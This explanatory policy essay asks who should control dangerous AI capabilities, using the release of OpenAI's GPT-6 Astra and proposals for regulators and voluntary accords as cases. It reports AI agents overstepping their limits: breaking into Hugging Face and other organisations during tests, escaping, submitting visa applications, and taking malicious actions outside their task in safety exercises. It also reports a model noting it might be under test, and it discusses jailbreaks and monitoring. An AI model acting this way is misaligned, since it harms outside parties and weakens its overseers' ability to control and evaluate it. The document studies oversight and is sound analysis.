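# Should a body independent of the developers control a dangerous capability?

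## What it means to separate control from building and using

A dangerous capability is something a technology can do that could cause mass harm if people misuse it or lose control of it. The standard example is a nuclear explosion. A newer one is an AI system's ability to find unknown software flaws and break into critical networks without human guidance. The control body is whoever has the final say over the technology's design, possession or use. It may be a ministry, a regulator, an international agency or the company that made the technology. Since the 1940s, people have argued over whether the control body should be separate from those who build the technology and those who want to use it.

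The developer is the organisation that designs and builds the technology, such as a weapons laboratory, an aircraft manufacturer or an AI company like OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It usually knows more about the product than anyone else, and it has the most to lose if the product is judged unsafe. It therefore has a conflict of interest when it decides whether the product is safe enough, even if its staff are honest. They have to choose the tests, set the pass marks and interpret ambiguous results after years of work on the product and with customers waiting.

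OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's strongest released model, shows how much judgment goes into deciding whether a model is dangerous. To learn whether Astra could help an expert create novel pathogens, OpenAI ran four tests, three of them new. It said the right threshold for each new test was difficult to set, and chose provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all the thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that the model did not belong in the top danger class for biology. The thresholds may well be sound, but OpenAI set them for its own model.

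The user is the organisation that wants to put the technology to work, such as an armed force, an airline or a ministry. Users value readiness over restraint. An air force wants to hold its own bombs because bombs held by another body may arrive too late, although the United States began by leaving its atomic weapons with a civilian commission. A team that defends a hospital network wants an AI model that writes working attack code on request, so the team can learn which holes to patch first. Safeguards slow users down and limit what they can do with the technology, while much of the harm prevented would have fallen on other people. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned customers that its new protections would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

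Both of these biases favor approval, so if only the developer and the user decide, neither gains from a refusal.

### Five powers

"Control" sounds like a single thing that a body either has or lacks. In practice it comes apart into five powers, which can lie in different hands:

- Approving the design means deciding what the thing may be able to do, and which safeguards it must have, before anyone finishes it.
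- Holding the thing means having physical or technical possession, or custody, so that nobody else can use it without the holder's act. For AI this comes down to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run it.
- Authorising use means deciding who may use the thing, when and for what. With AI the decision arises before any public release, because developers put new models to work inside their own companies first (internal deployment).
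- Inspecting means testing the thing, looking at how people handle it and demanding the records.
- Ordering a stop means halting work in progress or withdrawing something already in use.

In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an airliner, licenses and inspects the airlines, and can ground a fleet, but it does not hold the aircraft. This works because an airliner is hard to hide and easy to keep on the ground, which is not true of AI weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, creating an open-weight model, anyone can hold a copy and an order to stop using it can't be enforced. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, give this as one of their main reasons for doubting that nuclear-style controls would work for AI.

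The powers also depend on each other. A body that can only inspect can report a problem but not stop it, and a body that can order a stop but has no right to inspect must wait for the developer to tell it that something is wrong. There can still be reasons to separate two powers within government. Klyman and Piliero, using biological laboratories as their model, suggest that one agency might authorise labs and another shut them down. If one agency did both, closing a lab it had approved would mean reversing its own decision.

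### Independence and doctrine

A control body can be formally separate but still dependent in practice. Independence has four parts, and many real bodies have two or three of them.

Separating control from building and using is partly a matter of legal standing. A body with statutory powers can act over the developer's objection, whereas a body that works by agreement can act only while the developer agrees. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, works by agreement. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it evaluates models before release under arrangements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

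A body's independence also depends on who funds it. A testing firm that relies on contracts from developers risks losing the next one when it reports an unwelcome finding. A regulator funded by taxes or compulsory fees is less exposed to pressure from the developer, though the legislature can still cut its budget.

Without technical knowledge, a body with every legal power still has to take the developer's word. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The recommendations she found for domestic oversight include deep expertise inside the regulator. Experts also need time and access to the model. Good testers with three days and a restricted copy will learn less than mediocre testers with three months and the full model.

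The last part is freedom from political orders, which means that a minister can't dictate the answer in a particular case. Under the reworked agreements that Axios described, CAISI's testing has to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. That isn't improper, since CAISI belongs to the Secretary's department. But it means that CAISI's separation from the companies doesn't make it independent of the government, and a government with armed forces and intelligence agencies is itself a user.

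Independence allows a body to refuse, but what it refuses depends on its doctrine, meaning its written principles on what it protects, how much risk it tolerates, who bears the burden of proof and when it refuses. A body without its own doctrine ends up applying someone else's. An auditor who checks whether a company kept the promises in its safety policy applies the company's doctrine, even if the audit is honest. Similarly, an inspector who certifies that a weapon will fire when the commander wants it to applies the user's doctrine.

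Of the four elements, the burden of proof probably matters most in practice. Hatz describes affirmative safety, a principle central to modern nuclear regulation, under which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. If a test is inconclusive, the regulator must then refuse approval, whereas it would have to grant approval if it bore the burden of proving danger.

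Developers can have doctrines too, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is a fairly full one. The company aims to prevent severe harm from a few tracked capabilities. It accepts the risk that remains once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that harm, and it requires stronger protections at each higher class of danger. In August 2026 it also put the burden of proof on the side of caution, tightening its controls because it could not rule out the highest class. Unlike a developer subject to a regulator's doctrine, OpenAI can change this one itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it would revise the Framework towards broader safeguards, and it would have needed nobody's consent to narrow them instead.

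### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 after a month of unusually public deliberation, so we can say who held each power at each step.

The first step was to classify Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top class for cybersecurity in its Framework. A model is in this class if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote this definition, ran the tests that decided the classification and confirmed it on 1 September.

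In the most telling of those tests, OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. OpenAI reported that the model had a working attack after 29 hours against a build that lacked some of the public version's protections, and that it broke the public version after 12 more hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. To its credit, OpenAI judged its own model more dangerous than Irregular's results alone would have supported. But Irregular could not have imposed that judgment if OpenAI had preferred a milder one.

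OpenAI also set the security conditions, which is the closest equivalent here to approving a design. It required isolated test environments, encryption of the weights and monitoring of every run in which Astra could use tools, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not comply. OpenAI held the weights throughout, and customers use the model as a service without receiving a copy.

The outsiders' role was inspection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable general-purpose models but has no regulatory powers, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left unclear whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out the internet more clearly. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test Astra.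 It cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often remarked that it might be under test. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested for biological risks. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its maker forbids, and reported none that met the criteria for a serious one. Those criteria measured jailbreaks against OpenAI's policies, so the firms were applying the developer's own rules.

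OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the Trump administration had also reviewed Astra before release, under a voluntary scheme that can give officials up to 30 days with a model (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). The White House has not published the framework, and Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that most details of the process remain confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the reviewers looked for, or what would have happened if they had objected.

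OpenAI itself decided to release the model. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, a summary of which is public, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI also decided who would get access to which capabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme came first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow within days. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then widen access through a tier called Daybreak Blue, for which people apply to OpenAI.

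In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under the Daybreak Blue tier. The model is the same in both cases, so whoever authorises use of that tier largely decides who can use Astra to write such attacks.

Ten weeks earlier, the government had held part of that power. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the administration asked it to limit access to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, and OpenAI did so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman accepted the testing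 but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI had rated Sol one class below Critical. So on the public record, the government had more control over the weaker model, and no published rule explains why.

OpenAI has several times used its power to stop its own work. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, it suspended reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said that under its new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the end of September, it scrapped the release of a newer Astra model that "didn't quite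 meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026).

Governments can sometimes stop a model regardless of what its developer has agreed to. On 12 June an export control order barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and Anthropic switched both off for all users. But export controls are trade law and were not written to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to run. In Astra's case, then, outsiders inspected by invitation, the government had export controls in reserve, and OpenAI exercised the other powers itself.

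### Where five positions put the powers

People tend to hold one of five views on whether this arrangement is right. Some want a public regulator that can refuse. Several of the papers Hatz reviewed call for a single external oversight body with a clear mandate, like nuclear and aviation regulators. Others would leave decisions with developers, much as in Astra's release, and strengthen the outside checks through evaluators, who test the model, and auditors, who test whether the company kept its word. A third group prefers a body that the industry pays for and a public agency supervises.

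The fourth view puts building and controlling under one roof. Its classic statement is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, a US plan for an international organisation that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and alone carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Those who hold the fifth view distrust any single controller, or think that none could succeed. Klyman and Piliero, for instance, consider AI development too widely spread across firms and countries to lock down, and would rely mainly on norms of conduct and compulsory risk assessments. Each camp has its internal quarrels, but in their usual forms the five distribute the powers like this:

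| Position | Approves the design | Holds the thing | Authorises use | Inspects | Orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator that can refuse | Regulator | Developer, under the regulator's security rules | Regulator, by licence | Regulator | Regulator, by withdrawing the licence |
| Developer under outside checks | Developer | Developer | Developer | Outside evaluators and auditors, alongside the developer | Developer |
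| Industry-funded body under public supervision | Industry body, through its standards | Developer | Industry body | Industry body, with a public agency inspecting it in turn | Industry body, with the public agency in reserve |
| One body that builds and controls | That body | That body | That body, or the governments behind it | That body, or the governments behind it | That body, or the governments behind it |
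| No single controller | Each developer, within shared norms | Many holders; anyone, for open-weight models | Each holder, within the law | Several bodies | Several bodies; nobody, once weights are public |

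## The case for a public regulator that can refuse

Supporters of a public regulator would let developers keep their frontier models and give the regulator the other four powers, above all the power to refuse a release. They argue that a contract between an AI company and its customer protects only those two parties, although others also bear the risk, such as a hospital that a stranger attacks with the model. The victims in the summer of 2026 had even less connection to any sale, because they were attacked during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that, days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said its own models had hacked three organisations during testing.

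The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a lawsuit afterwards. The prospect of paying damages makes a company careful, but only up to the amount it could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss from lawsuits is $1 billion, and if it considers only its own finances, it will spend no more than that on prevention. A regulator that can withhold approval makes precautions a condition of doing business, whatever the company could pay later. Damages also can't compensate people killed in an engineered epidemic, and a company can't recall model weights once they are published.

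Supporters also think that a company has no standing to decide how much risk other people should accept. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the cross-party British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. One company could therefore hold back a model that another would release, and the public has no vote on either company's threshold.

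Governments already block models, but without a settled procedure. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, makes this point in *Check Before Launch* (2026), citing the export control order that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model in June. The administration issued the order without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or saying what had made the model safe. It issued no such order for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, and Sexton asks whether Anthropic's bad relations with the administration made the difference. If he is right that the White House already has a veto, a statute would mainly add requirements to give reasons, meet deadlines and treat developers equally.

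### From application to appeal

No Western country has a licensing law for frontier AI, but the proposals of 2026 are detailed enough to follow an application through one.

The law first has to define which models need a licence. Sexton would use both the amount of training and capability. A developer knows in advance how much computing power a training run will take, and an inspector can count it, but it is only a rough guide to danger because a better-designed model needs less of it to do the same things. Capability is what matters, but nobody can measure it until there is a model to test. The law could therefore require developers to notify the regulator of every run above a certain size, and to apply for a licence if tests then reveal a dangerous capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is already presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

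The law must also specify when a developer needs permission. A licence required only for public release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The British MPs therefore want safeguards to apply during development, including training, testing and internal deployment.

The developer then files evidence on what the model can do, how the company tested it, which safeguards reduce the danger, how the company protects the weights and how it will monitor use. Under the MPs' proposals, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator's staff would check the file and could run or commission further tests. Some of the relevant information is secret, so Sexton wants the reviewers to consult the intelligence agencies, which may know, for instance,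 that a hostile group is looking for the kind of help a model can give.

After its review, the regulator grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. It would probably rely mostly on conditions, since how dangerous a model is usually depends on who uses it. Sexton proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. OpenAI did something similar with Astra but chose the defenders itself, whereas under a licence the regulator could set the criteria. Sexton also wants refusals to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, so that a developer can reapply with better safeguards. The MPs would require a fresh assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or uses change materially. Developers keep updating their models after release, so a licence would otherwise soon be based on an outdated version of the model.

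If something goes wrong after approval, the regulator has to be able to act before a full hearing. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, proposes emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. The British MPs would let their regulator pause high-risk training and testing and suspend a running service. The regulator can't suspend an open-weight model once it is published, so its strictest review has to come before publication.

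A developer can challenge a refusal in court. Judges usually ask whether the regulator stayed within its powers, followed its procedure and had evidence for its conclusion, rather than deciding for themselves whether the product is safe. This gives the regulator a strong reason to write its reasoning down. If the court suspends the refusal while the case runs, the developer can release the model and make the judgment pointless. Leaving the refusal in force also carries a risk, because a mistaken one may keep a model off the market until newer models have overtaken it. Where the capability could cause mass harm, the refusal should probably stay in force and the court should hear the case quickly.

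### The doctrine behind a refusal

Such a body also needs a doctrine, or its decisions will depend on who reviews each case. Nuclear regulators make the operator prove safety, and many supporters want the same for AI. Sunstein's proposed commission would place some of the burden of proof on the regulator, because it would generally have to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules. The two approaches are compatible if the regulator has to justify its rules in general, and each developer then has to prove that its model meets them.

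Defining tolerable risk is harder. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace and industrial safety regulator, treats a yearly chance of death of one in 10,000 as the most that an industrial hazard may impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as low enough to need little further action. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further steps would cost grossly more than they are worth. Engineers can estimate such figures for a chemical plant from decades of component failures, but nobody can yet calculate the chance that a given model will help someone start an epidemic.

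An AI regulator would therefore have to base its limits on what testers can observe. It might refuse any model that can break into well-defended systems without human help, unless outside testers given several weeks and full access fail to get past the safeguards. No British authority has set limits of this kind, and the MPs' list of gaps begins with the missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk. The MPs would have ministers set the limits, the UK AI Security Institute supply the technical evidence and the regulator enforce the limits. That keeps the value judgment with people voters can remove, although those ministers also want AI for the armed forces and economic growth.

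A regulator needs a default rule for inconclusive tests. It could require every developer to tighten controls unless tests rule out the highest class of danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. But hospitals would then wait longer for a tool that finds their weak points, and the delay would not stop attackers who have a stolen or foreign model. A sensible regulator would therefore respond to an inconclusive test by allowing a narrower release and setting a date for the next test, and would refuse outright only when a mistake could not be undone.

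### How far the proposals go

Sunstein's commission would have five members, following the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It could investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, make rules and impose civil penalties, and it might have to publish a report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation. In principle Sunstein would like it to be independent of the president, though he doubts that US constitutional law now allows this. His proposal, the best known for an American AI regulator, leaves open whether the regulator could routinely refuse anything. The note on licensing, one of his 16 design notes, reads in full: "The AIRC might have licensing authority. (This is not clear.)"

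Under Third Way's plan, a developer may not release a model that fails the review. Sexton leaves open who would conduct it. He considers both CAISI, which is the Commerce Department's testing body, and private verification firms licensed by the government. CAISI could more easily use classified information, but choosing it would let the White House influence the decision. CAISI would also need far more money. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year.

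The British MPs go furthest. They want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment. Their ten gaps amount to an inventory of what Britain lacks:

- definitions of acceptable harm and risk
- a legal right of access to models
- independent verification of safety claims
- controls on training, containment and internal deployment
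- safety evidence before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a power to stop development or deployment
- safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
- clear liability and redress
- protection for whistleblowers

The MPs want the regulator to be distinct from UK AISI, which now works through voluntary cooperation. Separating them makes practical sense because companies may show more to a scientific body that can't punish them, and because an institute that also issued licences would have to defend its own test results whenever a developer challenged a refusal.

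In September another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had also called for a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). High-risk systems might then need approval before release (Legal Cheek, *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights*, 2026). Existing regulators have no such power. In February, officials from the equality, data protection and communications regulators told the committee that they would prefer a coordinating body to one super-regulator, because AI has so many uses (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor also warn in *AI & Human Rights* (2026) that a central body could lack specialist knowledge of each industry. These are good reasons to leave AI in hiring or medicine to the bodies that know those fields. They are weaker reasons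 to oppose a regulator for frontier models alone, because a model's ability to write attack code isn't specific to any one industry.

British governments usually take about two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply to the business committee would come in January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated his thinking to senior MPs on 30 November, when he called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, asked companies to be transparent, and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluation. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's account of the session, mentions no AI bill or new regulator. The government had earlier rejected a "kill switch" for switching off a model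 in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. For now, the government seems to prefer voluntary testing in the UK and international negotiation.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called instead for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities and keep a registry of serious incidents. They made the request in an open letter (Report news agency, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026, citing Reuters). Developers would at first keep frontier models air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and under independent oversight. As reported, the plan covers how laboratories hold and test their models but doesn't specify who would approve a release. The plan is the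 more direct remedy for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because agents with no internet connection can't attack a company online.

### What the European Commission can do

The nearest existing case is the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its AI Office has had enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Before then, it depended on developers' goodwill. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the company's Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after the EU had sought access for months, The Next Web reported.

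The AI Act obliges makers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, offensive hacking and loss of control. The AI Office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also fine a company for refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

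The Commission can't block a general-purpose model before its release on the European market, and can only withdraw one that is already out. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, but they don't need a licence to release a model, so no EU official had to approve Astra.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first legally binding requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

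ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why Brussels was questioning the two companies again. They had filed incident reports, but Brussels had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a problem for any regulator that relies on reports, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed.

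In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers already dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

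Four months is a short record, and the Commission can now fine a company that obstructs it. But the AI Office had only just sent its first requests when OpenAI released Astra. It is not yet clear that the Act can stop a dangerous model, and it was not designed to do so in advance.

### Whether licences protect the incumbents

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep out new competitors. Paperwork, testing and waiting for approval may cost a small company almost as much as a large one, though the small company has less money. Established companies also have much of the expertise that a regulator needs to write its rules.

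In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs and generative AI* (2024). The committee wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's silence on open weights also drew accusations that it wanted regulatory protection.

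The standard reply is to confine the duties to the few developers at the frontier, which can presumably pay for the tests if they can pay for a frontier training run. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory safety rules that focus on the largest AI companies. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* pointed out that rich companies can absorb expensive testing more easily, but held that OpenAI's self-interest does not make the proposal wrong. Sexton's scheme requires that compliance not be so onerous that it deters responsible competition.

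That reply works today but will weaken as capabilities get cheaper to build. If a small firm can build in two years what only OpenAI can build now, its model will be just as dangerous, and the regulator can't exempt it for being small. But the regulator could lower the cost of applying. A levy on the largest developers could pay for everyone's tests, and the regulator could publish the safeguards it has accepted so that later applicants can copy them.

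Open-weight developers are a harder case. If a licence requires the developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no company can get a licence for an open-weight release, however rich it is. The rule is meant to exclude these releases, and an exemption for small firms would not change that. Supporters of licensing should therefore acknowledge the exclusion and defend it on safety grounds.

### Prospects in the new US Congress

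Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 2027, when the Congress elected in November 2026 first meets. It would have private verification firms audit developers. A firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But as Sexton points out, nobody would have to decide before a release whether the model should be released. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence and a wider moratorium on AI development until the country has safety rules, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

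Until January 2029, any licensing law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which in practice means many votes from his own party. His administration has so far chosen a voluntary accord with six companies and no formal enforcement mechanism. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, therefore looks more likely than an agency that must approve every frontier model. It would give the United States a legal way to stop a model, but a member of the president's cabinet would make the decision.

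## The case for developers keeping control under outside checks

Supporters of developer control would let the company decide when to release a model, but would have outsiders test the model, audit the company and sue it if it breaks its commitments. Their main reason is that the developer knows the model best. Its staff chose the training data, watched the training run and can read the test logs, whereas a licensing agency would mostly see a file the developer had compiled. OpenAI put Astra in its top danger class largely because of what its own experts had seen the model do to a browser.

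The developer can also act faster, because it runs the machines. OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work. The European AI Office was still sending written questions in November about agents that had escaped in the summer. An agency with more staff would respond faster, but it would usually still have to wait for the developer to report the problem.

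Supporters also distrust the people who would hold a veto. In June President Trump issued an executive order that expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime. A president who dislikes a company could use a formal licence in the same way, with clearer legal authority.

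Developers would make public promises and answer for them, rather than ask permission. Anthropic took this position when it endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, praising the principle of "trust but verify" and preferring disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill. A test method written into a statute can be out of date within a year. A company can revise its safety policy in a week, and if it has to publish the policy, everyone can see what it changed. A published policy can also support legal claims, because a false statement about safety can break consumer protection law, and people harmed by a model can cite the policy as evidence of which precautions the company itself thought necessary.

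Because lawsuits can't cover the largest harms, supporters add other checks, which range from a voluntary promise to a court order.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft's chief executive and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The document makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

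1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

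Because the accord applies to training, it covers some dangers that a check on public releases would miss. But the external auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write standards themselves.

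The auditor's report goes to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it. If the board did nothing, nobody else would have the power to act under the accord. According to the text, Congress or regulators might later turn the commitments into law. For now, the commitments create no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

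On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

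On this timetable, an auditor could start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The gap may just reflect how long it takes to agree on standards. An early auditor could help to write them, but it would then be checking controls it had helped to design.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, handles the government's side of the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the division of work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies give early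 warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". The accord contains no penalty to back this up, although the administration still has export controls. The Force can therefore put considerable pressure on a company, but it has no procedure for refusing a model. Some would leave it without one. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the accord as a path to self-regulation and calls it "in many ways a positive step" (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

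### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised something more demanding. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. The main differences from ordinary testing are more time and a place inside the company. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, whereas an evaluator who stays for months can follow a model from training into internal deployment and check what managers say against the logs. The evaluator may also find a dangerous capability before the company has committed to a launch date.

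The value of outside evaluation depends on what the evaluators may see and whom they may tell. If they can read everything but may speak only to management, the company gains a second opinion and the public learns nothing. If they must also report to a government department, management can't hide a bad result. Under a voluntary pledge, the company negotiates both terms and can end the arrangement.

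Five weeks after the essay, its ideas had not yet become legislative text. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that some of Amodei's proposals were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to put them into policy language. The accord's 31 December deadline doesn't settle the matter either, because an external auditor need not be embedded.

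A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress contains part of the idea. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, credited it with using auditors continuously and giving them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would. He thought the access rules still needed work and might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches (thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Under the draft, evaluators who found a grave and imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department, even if the company objected.

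### State laws

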